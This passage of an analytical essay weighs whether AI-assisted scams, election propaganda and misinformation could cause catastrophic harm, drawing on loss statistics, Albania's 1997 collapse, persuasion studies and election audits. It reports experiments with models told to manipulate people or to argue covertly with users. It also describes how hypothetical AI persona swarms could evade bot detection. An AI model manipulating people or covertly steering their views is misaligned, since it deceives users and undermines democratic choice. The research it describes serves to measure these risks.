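| 4.3%, the FBI's share of losses | $2.9 billion | $2.9 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.3 billion |
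| 12%, Gallup's share of scams | $8.2 billion | $8.2 billion | $4.1 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 23%, Gallup's share adjusted for larger losses | $16 billion | $16 billion | $8 billion | $1.6 billion |

Suppose a criminal business employs 100 people to write to victims and steals $10 million a year. If it replaces half its writers with chatbots and still steals $10 million, victims might attribute $5 million of that to AI, even though total losses are the same and the business has only cut its wage bill. If it then spends the savings on contacting more people and steals another $5 million, AI has added $5 million to losses. The complaints that reach the FBI could look much the same in both cases.

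Undetected AI use, by contrast, would make the count of AI-related losses too low. The FBI notes that victims linked AI to only a small share of all investment losses, and concludes that many of them don't realise how far it may be involved. That may be true, but the small share doesn't prove it, because we would see the same thing if most investment scammers weren't using AI.

Trends in total losses give a rough limit on how much AI has added. Losses reported to the FBI rose by 26% between 2024 and 2025. If AI had caused that entire rise, it would have added about a fifth of the 2025 total, or $14 billion when scaled to Gallup's estimate of total losses. But losses were already growing fast before chatbots became widely available at the end of 2022. They rose by about 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, then by between 21% and 33% in each of the next three years. The pandemic may have raised the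 earlier rates by pushing much of life online, so growth might have slowed further without AI. Still, growth did not jump when chatbots became widely available.

An FTC official attributed part of the latest rise in the agency's loss figures to a sharp increase in people reporting losses of $100,000 or more, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025*. Long-running investment scams, for which AI is useful, could produce that pattern. A rising market in cryptocurrency, which was involved in more than half of the losses reported to the FBI, could also produce it.

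A reasonable estimate is therefore that AI adds a few billion dollars a year to American scam losses. The figure could be less than $1 billion. An estimate above $16 billion is hard to justify without assuming that scammers use AI far more often than victims notice, and that most of the scams that use AI succeed only because of it.

### Against $100 billion and against the economy

The losses AI adds in one year fall well short of the $100 billion threshold for the Delphi panel's top severity level. Total losses from all American scams might exceed it, based on the Federation's figures or the upper end of Gallup's range, but most of that money would have been lost even without AI.

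The panel was asked about a five-year period, though, and fraud is growing. If AI featured in $8.2 billion of losses in the first year and that amount grew by 25% a year, the five-year total would be about $67 billion. If AI caused only half of those losses, it would account for about $34 billion. With a first-year figure of $16 billion, the corresponding amounts would be about $131 billion and $66 billion.

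Worldwide losses come closer to the threshold. Lukosiute and colleagues' central estimate for the global cost of cybercrime, including security spending, was $500 billion a year. If AI were involved in 4.3% of that, the share in the FBI's figures, the AI-related cost would be about $21 billion a year, or $107 billion over five years without any growth. This calculation assumes that AI caused all of that cost and that the American percentage applies in other countries, where scammers may use AI more or less. Still, someone who defines a catastrophe as $100 billion in total losses can't rule one out.

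American scam losses are small relative to the country's economy, which produces roughly $30 trillion a year. Gallup's $68 billion is about 0.2% of annual output, the Federation's $148.2 billion is 0.5%, and $8.2 billion is less than 0.03%.

National percentages don't show how much hardship fraud causes in individual households. One adult in ten lives in a household that scammers hit in 2025, and 21% of these people told Gallup that it had caused severe financial hardship. That is more than 5 million adults. Poorer households suffered most. Even among those who got all their money back, 17% reported severe hardship, since they had to pay for rent and food before the refund arrived. One woman who recovered her money after three days said that three days could mean "a tank of gas to get to work".

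### Albania, 1996–97

Fraud has destroyed public order in at least one modern state, Albania. The country emerged from communism in 1991 as the poorest in Europe, with three badly functioning state banks and a population with no experience of financial markets. Private companies began to take deposits at very high interest rates. Some owned real businesses and others almost nothing, but by 1996 all the main ones were pyramid schemes, which pay earlier investors with money from later ones and fail once new deposits no longer cover what they owe.

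*The Rise and Fall of Albania's Pyramid Schemes* (Jarvis, 2000), written for the International Monetary Fund, reports that the leading companies offered 6% a month in January 1996. Newer schemes then competed with them by offering higher returns, and by November one was promising to triple deposits in three months. People sold their houses to invest. Farmers drove so many animals to market that one resident remembered the capital smelling and sounding like a slaughterhouse.

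By then the schemes owed their depositors $1.2 billion, almost half of Albania's gross domestic product (GDP), and about two-thirds of the population had invested. Jarvis's longer paper, *The Rise and Fall of the Pyramid Schemes in Albania* (2000), also has a table that puts the debts at 64% of GDP and the depositors at 51% of the population. These shares count people rather than households, but even at 51%, few families can have stayed out.

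On 19 November 1996 a scheme called Sude stopped paying, and people stopped putting new money into all the others. In January 1997 Sude and Gjallica, a much larger company based in the southern city of Vlorë, went bankrupt, and riots broke out. By March the government had lost control of the south. Most of the army and police had deserted, and looters had taken about a million weapons from the armouries. The government resigned. Some 2,000 people died in the violence, and an Italian-led multinational force came in to help restore order.

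The size of the debt doesn't explain this by itself. Many individual losses were small in dollars. Xhafferi, the scheme with the most members, owed nearly 1.2 million people an average of $250 each, half the median loss in Gallup's survey. But Albania's income per person was about $745 a year, so $250 was a third of a year's income.

Albanians also lost their money at the same time. One scheme's default made people doubt all the others, and when the schemes stopped paying, depositors could see that their neighbours had lost their savings too. In Granovetter's terms, many people reached their threshold for rioting within a few weeks of one another.

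Albanians also had reason to blame the government. Several of the companies had contributed to the ruling party's 1996 campaign, and the president had publicly defended them. In November, as the schemes were beginning to fail, the prime minister and the speaker of parliament accepted medals from the largest company. Many Albanians already believed that the ruling party had rigged the election in May. The government had little authority left when it needed soldiers and police to obey it.

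Jarvis attributes most of the economic damage to the disorder, during which factories closed and rioters burned customs posts and tax offices. Output fell by about 7% in 1997, then grew by 8% the following year, even though the government never compensated depositors from its budget. The economy, at least, recovered from a collapse that would count as a catastrophe for Albania on almost any definition.

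### Could today's scams tip a state?

In the United States, a debt as large relative to the economy as Albania's would be roughly $15 trillion, more than 200 times Gallup's estimate of a year's losses to scams. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the Albanian debt built up over several years and included interest that existed only on paper. But ten years of American losses at Gallup's rate would total only about 2% of one year's output.

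American victims lose their money at different times to different strangers, and most never meet one another. Many also blame themselves, according to interviews for Gallup's *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026). Where rules require banks to refund customers, the banks bear part of the loss. Although 82% of adults think the government does too little to prevent scams, their complaint is that officials are slow, which is much less serious than seeing the prime minister accept a medal from the thief.

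The countries where scammers work may resemble Albania more closely. According to the FBI, organised criminal groups in South-East Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams, using trafficked people as forced labour. Americans alone reported losing $7.2 billion to this kind of fraud in 2025. Cambodia, which hosts some of the scam compounds where these people work, has an economy of about $50 billion a year. An industry on this scale could rival legal ones there, even after its owners have divided the money among several countries and hidden much of it abroad.

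For a host country, the immediate danger is corruption. A criminal industry this lucrative can buy protection from officials and police, much as the Albanian schemes had the support of ministers. Some of those schemes probably also relied partly on income from smuggling into Yugoslavia. They raised their interest rates within weeks of the end of the sanctions that had made smuggling profitable, which suggests how a sudden loss of criminal income can destabilise a country that depends on it. But the compounds' victims mostly live abroad. If the compounds closed, local workers, landlords and officials would lose income, but the closures would not wipe out the savings of half the population.

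AI chatbots may help the compounds reach more victims. But they may also replace the captive workers and let the owners set up anywhere, which would make the industry less important to any one host country. The FBI's figures don't separate AI's contribution to the compounds from its contribution to other investment scams, so there is no way yet to tell which effect is larger.

Albania's losses brought down the government even though they were spread over more than a million people, because they were large relative to incomes, came all at once and were easy to blame on people in power. Ordinary scams in a rich country, with or without AI, have none of these features. A single fraudulent investment scheme could have all of them if it drew in much of a small, poor country's savings and then failed. AI could help promote such a scheme through fake endorsements and long conversations with investors,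 but the Albanian companies attracted investors without it, using word of mouth, television advertising and sponsorship of a football team.

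## Can AI-made propaganda decide elections?

Losses from unconnected scams add up, because every theft leaves someone poorer, but propaganda for opposing sides can cancel out. If one propagandist wins a voter for the left and another wins a voter for the right, the result stays the same. Propaganda can therefore change an election only if most of the small efforts favor the same side, or if one operation is large enough to matter by itself.

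To decide an election, AI has to persuade individual voters, reach enough of them, and shift more votes than the winner's margin. Experiments show that it can persuade people who talk with it. There is much less evidence that persuasive AI reaches many voters, and nobody has shown that it changed a national result.

### Persuading one person

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI can now persuade people more effectively than humans who do so competitively or professionally. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with either an AI model or a human arguing for it, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

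The human side included 56 debaters. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
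|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI seems to persuade people better than human debaters do because it writes more, and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and began arriving in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. An AI held to human length and speed did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to move opinion further, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants could rarely tell them apart, so a propagandist with a weak case loses little by inventing evidence.

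Hackenburg and colleagues also gave participants a £1 bonus and asked them to donate some of it to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, and canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. AI can therefore change what people do as well as what they tell a researcher, although giving up part of a £1 bonus is much easier than voting against one's party.

Opinions of candidates move less than opinions of policies. In American trials described in PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, a chat of about six minutes moved support for a presidential candidate by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale, which is still more than a typical video advertisement does. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in survey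 experiments with 19,145 people.

Google DeepMind has tested manipulation, defined more narrowly as persuasion that bypasses a person's ability to reason. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, finance and health. One group talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which was told to use particular manipulative tactics. Another talked to the same model with a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. The control group read cards that also favoured one side, so the comparison shows what conversation adds to one-sided reading.

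The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, though it had the least success on health. Using manipulative tactics more often did not reliably make it more effective, so a developer that counts such tactics in a model's replies will learn little about how many people the model could sway. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, DeepMind's summary of the work, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

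### Who would have the conversation?

All of these researchers paid people to have a conversation that the AI steered. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After the voters had used it as they liked for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

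For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It had instructions to raise the subject only where it fitted naturally. The other two groups used an unaltered chatbot. At the end, people in one of those groups each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

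If the policy had been on a ballot, the eight weeks of covert argument would have moved the vote by about 1 percentage point, and the one open conversation would have moved it by 21. The covert effect on the vote was statistically indistinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval: −1.6 to 3.7 points). A more sensitive scale of opinion showed a small covert effect, about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

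Part of the explanation is that the subject rarely came up. The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never saw a mention, even though participants were paid for holding at least ten conversations a week and the researchers later added economic news stories to create openings. Even among people who received the argument, the estimated effect was less than a fifth of that of the open conversation. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

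Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased than the unaltered one, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that made its chatbot push harder would probably persuade more people per conversation, but would also lose more users and be easier to catch.

The experiment imitates a company that secretly changes its own product, but most propagandists have a harder task. A political operative or a foreign agency can't rewrite the instructions of a chatbot that millions of people already use. It has to persuade strangers to talk to its own bot, and few people are looking for that conversation. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, when elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, and requests for advice on how to vote came up in about 0.01%.

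These shares could grow. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* reports that political use rose by about 20% in states that held primaries in May, although only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. More than a billion people use AI, so even a small share means many conversations. But a mainstream chatbot's answer to a question about a tax proposal is not propaganda unless someone has tampered with the chatbot or its sources.

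How long the effect lasts also matters, because most people don't vote right after talking to a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that praised it, and about 60% of the effect remained after three weeks. Conversations shortly before an election are therefore far more useful to a campaign than conversations many months earlier.

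### What people found in the elections of 2024

About half the world's population could vote in national elections in 2023 and 2024, and many commentators expected AI fakes to disrupt them. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan checked that prediction against 78 known uses of AI in the 2024 elections, collected by the magazine *WIRED*. They report in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that half were not meant to deceive. For instance, one candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to speak to voters.

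For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that a similar fake could have been made without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars, by hiring an actor, a voice impersonator or a photo editor. That includes the best-known case, a fake call in President Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary. The News Literacy Project, an educational charity, also found seven times as many cheap fakes (such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut video) as AI fakes in the American campaign.

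Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, found 16 AI-made fakes that spread widely in the British general election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined. They found no sign that any of them had measurably changed a result.

Both counts include only fakes that someone noticed, which is more likely for public videos than for private messages. They also count each fake once, whether a hundred people saw it or ten million. The cost comparison works better for a single picture than for a conversation. An actor can imitate a president for a few hundred dollars, but arguing separately with each of 100,000 voters would take a large paid staff without AI, so this is where AI has its clearest advantage. The audits show that AI fakes did little in 2024, but they don't test persuasion by chatbot, which hardly anyone seems to have tried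 on voters at scale.

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that the fears were misplaced for reasons that will still apply after the 2024 campaigns. Party loyalty, income, religion and friends already influence most voters, and a new message has to compete for attention with everything else on their screens. Tailoring messages to individuals has helped less than campaigns hoped, and people give more weight to sources they already trust. Simon and Altay think the most influential falsehoods come from politicians themselves.

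Much of their evidence comes from field experiments with ordinary campaigning. One review pooled 40 experiments on advertising and personal contact in American general elections, and its best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. In a separate experiment, researchers removed political advertisements from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and detected no change in turnout or in views of the candidates. Americans spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 campaigns, and would probably have found an easy way to win votes with money if one existed.

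This is good evidence about reach and loyalty, but weaker evidence about conversations with AI, which persuade people more than the advertisements in those studies did. An average effect of zero also doesn't rule out effects that are too small to detect but large enough to decide a close election.

### Romania's annulled vote

Romania's 2024 presidential election seems to contradict the audits. In November, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put in single figures, won the first round with about 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. Ten days after the vote, the president released intelligence files that described a coordinated TikTok campaign for Georgescu, with thousands of accounts that became active shortly before the vote and undeclared payments to influencers. The Constitutional Court then annulled the election.

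The files gave reason to think that someone had broken campaign finance rules and used networks of accounts to promote one candidate. They contained much less evidence about who was responsible. Officials suspected Russia, but Romanian journalists later reported that the National Liberals, a party in the government, had paid for one of the influencer campaigns that ended up helping Georgescu. The files also did not show how many votes the campaign had changed. Many Romanians were angry with the established parties and may have voted for Georgescu for that reason. The Venice Commission, a panel of constitutional experts that advises European governments, later warned that a court should not annul an election based on classified intelligence alone.

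The court's ruling mentioned the undisclosed use of AI but did not show what AI had contributed. The files described paid influencers, coordinated accounts and posts designed to make TikTok recommend them. None of these methods requires generative AI, and no one can trace the result to a well-documented AI-made video or text. AI's effect on the result is unknown and may have been close to zero.

Romania does show that an outsider can reach a very large audience quickly when a platform's recommendations help him. It also shows that a small number of votes can change a contest with several candidates. Fewer than 3,000 votes separated second place from third, and only the top two would have advanced to the runoff. When Romania voted again in May 2025, the authorities had barred Georgescu from standing, and the centrist Nicușor Dan defeated a nationalist by about seven points.

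### The elections of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, forgers faked a candidate's withdrawal in at least two campaigns. On the eve of a city election in Buenos Aires, a fake video showed the former president Mauricio Macri announcing that his party's leading candidate had pulled out. She finished a distant third. Days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly ending her campaign, but she won with 63% of the vote. Both fakes left little time for a correction, though neither race was close enough for the fake to have plausibly changed the winner.

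By the American midterms of November 2026, AI had become an ordinary campaign tool. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-made advertisements, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle (Deck 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Republican-affiliated groups made 90% of the advertisements. Before the vote, Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no notice that AI had been involved.

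Some of these advertisements were crude fabrications. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), from China's state news agency, describes one in which a Democratic candidate for the Senate laughs at cards reading "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". Many viewers would have taken this as mockery, but others may not have. The sponsors reached viewers in the traditional way, by buying airtime.

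The Republicans then lost control of both chambers of Congress. Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country, won a Senate seat in Texas. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) likewise concluded that AI ads did not seem to sway voters.

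That conclusion is probably right about who won Congress, but the results alone can't show that the advertisements had no effect. Without them, the Republicans might have lost by more. A party that expects to lose may also be more willing to try something new, in which case its weakness would have led to the spending. To measure the effect, a researcher would have to compare similar places that did and didn't receive the advertisements. The results do rule out an effect strong enough to outweigh everything else on voters' minds.

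Foreign operatives tried to reach the existing audiences of news outlets. A month before the vote, OpenAI reported that it had stopped an Iranian effort to place almost 100 fabricated stories, by seven invented reporters, in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that ChatGPT had helped create both the reporters and their stories, and that legitimate outlets had published some of the stories. A local newspaper has readers who trust it, unlike a new social media account. But the number of stories doesn't show how many voters read them, let alone how many changed their minds.

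### How many votes could it move?

A rough calculation shows when these effects could matter. The share of voters who switch sides and stay switched until election day equals the share a campaign reaches, times the share of those people who switch, times the fraction of switches that last. The margin changes by twice that amount, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other.

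Suppose that a chatbot reaches voters three weeks before an election and that 4 in every 100 of them switch candidates. This figure comes from the 4-point shift in the American trials. It is a high estimate, because a person whose support for a candidate rises from 20 to 24 out of 100 will still vote for someone else. If 60% of the switches last, as in the experiment on social media, 2.4 of every 100 people reached will vote differently. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin would change by 4.8 points if the chatbot reached every voter, or by 0.048 points for each 1% of voters reached.

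In 2020 Joe Biden won Georgia by 11,779 votes out of about 5 million, a margin of 0.24 percentage points. To reverse that result, the chatbot would have had to reach 5% of the state's voters, or 250,000 people. If the margin had been 10 points, the chatbot would not have reversed the result even by reaching every voter.

| Case | Switchers per 100 people reached | Share that lasts | Change in margin if it reaches every voter | Reach needed to overturn 0.24 points | Reach needed to overturn 10 points |
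|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate, three weeks before the vote | 4 | 60% | 4.8 points | 5% | Impossible |
| Candidate, several months before | 4 | 15% | 1.2 points | 20% | Impossible |
| Unfamiliar policy, three weeks before | 21 | 60% | 25 points | 1% | 40% |
| Chatbot that covertly argues until the vote | 1 | 100% | 2 points | 12% | Impossible |

The row on an unfamiliar policy is based on the open conversation about basic income. It suggests that a referendum on a subject few people have thought about would be easier to swing than a contest between known candidates, but voters in a real referendum would have heard from both sides by polling day. In the last row, reach is the share of voters who use the altered chatbot, whether or not it ever raises the subject with them. The 1-point effect used in that row could also be zero.

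All of these figures assume that nobody runs an opposing campaign. If one side's chatbots reached 5% of voters and the other side's equally persuasive chatbots reached 4%, the net effect would be that of one side reaching 1%. This cancellation is the main reason election manipulation by many unconnected people adds up less reliably than fraud. The effects do not fully cancel when one side uses the technology much more, as Republicans did with AI advertisements in 2026.

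A lack of evidence that AI swung an election is only mildly reassuring when the race was very close. Reversing Georgia's result would have meant changing the votes of about one person in 800. An experiment like the one Velez and colleagues ran would need more than a million participants to detect so small a change. Researchers therefore probably couldn't prove whether AI had swung an election that close.

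### Could swarms of AI personas reach everyone?

Kapoor and Narayanan call distribution the bottleneck for influence operations, because AI makes false content easier to produce but no easier to put in front of people. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove this bottleneck. It describes a hypothetical swarm of thousands of AI-controlled personas that keep stable identities, remember past conversations and work towards a shared goal while each writes in a different style.

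Such a swarm would build its own audience by mapping a social network to find receptive communities, joining them and gaining followers over months. Its personas would like and answer one another's posts so that the platform's software would recommend them to real users. The swarm could test many versions of a message, keep whichever spread best, and do all this with little human supervision. Its accounts would not post identical text at the same moment, so methods that catch older bot networks might miss them.

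The personas also wouldn't need to win arguments, because people often judge an opinion by how many others seem to share it. A swarm could shift their views by making a fringe position look popular among people like them. In crowds like those Granovetter described, a false impression of how many have already joined could be enough to make the rest join.

Past operations of this kind are less alarming. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency employed people to run a large network of fake Twitter accounts. Schroeder and colleagues note that 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They reply that human staff were slow and expensive, and that the agency also wanted to spread distrust. But cost doesn't explain why so few users saw most of the content. People who already agree with a message are the most likely to follow the accounts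 that post it, and a cheaper operation would face the same problem.

In the Georgia example, 10,000 personas would need to hold only 25 conversations each to reach 250,000, which is easy for software. Getting enough voters to take part would be harder. If one stranger in 20 answered and stayed for a long political discussion, the swarm would have to approach all 5 million voters in the state. If one in 100 did, it would have to approach 25 million people, more than twice Georgia's population. Public posts reach more people than private conversations, but a passing post probably persuades each person much less, just as the brief mentions of basic income were less persuasive.

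A swarm that embedded itself in real communities for a year might get a better response than one that sent messages to strangers. AI agents that can run a whole campaign, from opening accounts to answering replies, make that more feasible than it was in 2024. Schroeder and colleagues present the resulting harms as conditional, and accept that people may respond by moving to smaller groups or relying more on verified news outlets. A documented swarm with a large audience of real people who did not already agree with it would support their case. The Iranian operation had seven personas and relied on existing newspapers for its readers.

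The bottleneck may also be weaker in some countries than in others. Kapoor and Narayanan say their argument fits best in close, polarised races where the parties are similarly able to reach voters, so people already hear as much propaganda as they want. Where one side has most of the money or controls the press, AI could help a weak opposition catch up, or help a government drown it out. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) extends the concern about swarms to Africa, where fewer researchers have run the kind of experiments that reassure people about American voters.

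### Would one swung election be a catastrophe?

If AI did swing a national election, that would be a serious wrong whatever happened next, because voters would have a government they would not otherwise have chosen. Whether it would be catastrophic depends on what that government did. A president can start a war or mishandle an epidemic, and either could kill thousands of people, enough to meet OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. But the winner might also govern much as the loser would have.

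As in Granovetter's crowd, many other things could have changed the result of a race as close as Georgia's, such as rain in one city or a clumsy debate answer. A society that could not survive the wrong candidate winning by 0.24 points would be in danger at every close election, with or without AI.

The usual remedy for a bad result is the next election. A swung vote is much harder to repair if the winner uses office to prevent a fair contest, for example by jailing opponents or taking control of the bodies that count votes. A leader needs the cooperation of courts, officials and security forces to do that, and propaganda before polling day doesn't secure it. The rubric of Saeri and colleagues places election interference far below an authoritarian takeover, which makes sense if the lasting loss of free elections matters most. Still, its rating of "minor" seems too low for a stolen national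 vote.

Propaganda could also help end free elections without changing any votes. Schroeder and colleagues describe how AI swarms could spread doubt about courts and electoral commissions until the public accepts "emergency" measures, such as postponing an election or rejecting a certified result. A large winning margin offers less protection against this, because the propaganda targets confidence in the count.

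The 2026 midterms partly tested that route, although the rumours were not specifically AI-made. *After the Vote*, a review by the social media monitoring company Open Measures, reports that thousands of accounts spread claims on election day that power cuts and faulty machines were deliberate sabotage. The claims lost much of their force after President Trump said that he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results. He later shared posts questioning the voting machines, but these did not spread much further and led to no disruptive protests. The number of rumours seems to have mattered less than whether people in power were prepared to act on them.

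## Can false information cause mass deaths, riots or bank runs?

The election-day rumours of 2026 led to little disorder, but elsewhere false claims have preceded epidemics, riots and mass killings. Most of the closely studied cases date from before generative AI, so they give an idea of how much damage false information could do without it.

### Vaccines

Many people blamed falsehoods on social media for Americans' reluctance to take COVID-19 vaccines. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) tested that explanation in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*. They estimated how many people saw a story and how much it influenced each of them, then multiplied the two to get the story's total effect.

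The researchers began with experiments on 18,725 people, comparing the vaccination intentions of people who had and had not seen particular stories. False stories made people less willing to take a vaccine. But the best predictor of a story's effect was how strongly it implied that vaccines were bad for health, according to VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation*. The researchers then used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links on Facebook, and multiplied each prediction by the link's number of views. By this method, a story that lowers willingness by 1 percentage point among 100,000 viewers does as much damage as one that lowers it by 0.01 points among 10 million.

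Facebook stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false received 8.7 million views in the first three months of 2021, or 0.3% of all views of vaccine-related links. Averaged over every American Facebook user, they lowered willingness to get vaccinated by about 0.05 points. Unflagged stories that encouraged doubts about vaccines lowered it by about 2.28 points, a 46-fold difference according to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*.

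One *Chicago Tribune* article, about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination, reached more than 50 million Facebook users. CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, reported that the article had over six times as many views as all the flagged stories combined. Even if each view of a flagged story had done five times as much damage as a view of the article, the article would have done more damage in total. The article was accurate. The doctor had died and health officials were investigating, though many readers may have concluded that the vaccine had killed him.

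The sceptical content had a tiny effect on each person but reached a very large number of people. In an exploratory calculation, the researchers estimated that as many as 3 million more Americans might have taken a vaccine without it. COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, or about one in 300. If just one in 1,000 of those 3 million died for lack of a vaccine, that would be 3,000 deaths, enough to meet OpenAI's threshold of "thousands".

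The estimate assumes that people who scroll past a story react much as they would in an experiment, and that their intentions predict their behavior. Other researchers have found weaker effects. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments in which a single true or false story did not significantly change willingness to take a vaccine. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, describes the average effect on intentions as small. But an experiment can easily miss a change of one percentage point, which would be more than 2 million people among Facebook's American users.

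Generative AI would have made the falsehoods easier to write, but the falsehoods did little of the damage. If AI had multiplied the views of flagged stories by ten, their effect would have risen to about half a point, less than a quarter of the effect of the unflagged ones. AI could do more harm by helping people select and reframe true stories, which fact-checkers have less reason to flag. But the *Tribune* article was news reporting, not misuse.

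Samoa suffered far more in proportion to its size. In July 2018, two children died there after nurses mistakenly mixed their measles vaccine with a muscle relaxant instead of water. Local campaigners then used Facebook to discourage vaccination, and coverage fell to 31%. Measles broke out the following year and killed 83 people in a country of 200,000, according to *What Arguments against COVID-19 Vaccines Run on Facebook in Poland*. The same death rate in the United States would kill about 140,000 people.

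The campaigners caused only part of the fall in coverage, because the Samoan government had suspended the vaccine for months. Measles spreads easily once fewer than about 95% of people are immune, and immunity in Samoa had dropped below that level well before anyone fell ill. The outbreak ended after the authorities vaccinated 95% of those eligible.

The AI-made health fakes found so far are much smaller in scale. For instance, in December 2025 someone used a deepfake of a real public health expert to sell menopause supplements on TikTok. Such a scam wastes money and could lead some women to put off proper treatment, but it does far less harm than an epidemic.

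### Myanmar

Myanmar's army began killing civilians from the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and burning their villages in August 2017, after attacks by Rohingya insurgents. More than 650,000 people had fled to Bangladesh by the following March, according to Firstpost's *UN investigation experts claim that Facebook played a role*. A United Nations fact-finding mission considered 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate.

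Facebook was by then almost the whole internet for many people in Myanmar, and hatred of the Rohingya was common on it. Time reported that the mission's chair, Marzuki Darusman, said in March 2018 that social media had played a "determining role". In its full report later that year, the mission used a milder word and called the role "significant", according to Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018). The mission also asked for an independent examination of how far Facebook posts had led to violence, so it did not regard the question as settled.

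UN investigators later found that much of the hatred was organised. *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), by the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, analysed posts made on 43 Facebook pages between July and December 2017. It concluded that the military had secretly run a "systematic and coordinated" campaign to spread fear and hatred of the Rohingya, according to Prothom Alo's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech*.

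The army therefore supplied both the propaganda and the soldiers. The posts may have made civilians more willing to join in or look away, but the generals didn't need to win over the public before giving orders. An earlier riot in Myanmar suggests how much the army's involvement mattered. In July 2014, a false rape accusation spread on Facebook in Mandalay, and two people died in the violence that followed. The platform and the prejudice were much the same in 2017, but an army carried out the attacks and thousands died.

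Hate speech and state power made each other more dangerous, which is a clear case of interaction but not of aggregate harm, because a single organisation with a command structure ran the campaign. AI could have saved the army some writing, but it had enough staff to do the work by hand. The advocacy group Human Rights Myanmar still found 612 posts with actionable hate speech during a year of monitoring Facebook, Telegram and TikTok. Nobody could predict violence from such a count without also knowing who is armed and what they intend.

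### Riots in England and France

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. Within hours, people online were falsely claiming that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker called "Ali Al-Shakati". Riots broke out in Southport the next day and spread to other towns, where crowds attacked mosques and hotels that housed asylum seekers, but nobody was killed in the riots. Police made more than 1,500 arrests and worked about 40,000 extra shifts in ten days, according to About Manchester's *Parliament committee finds no evidence of two-tier policing during last summer's riots*.

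Two parliamentary committees examined the role of false claims. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025) concluded that online activity, including software that recommended harmful and misleading posts, had "played a key part" in driving the violence. According to The Independent, the Home Affairs Committee partly blamed legal limits on what police could disclose about a suspect, which "created an information vacuum".

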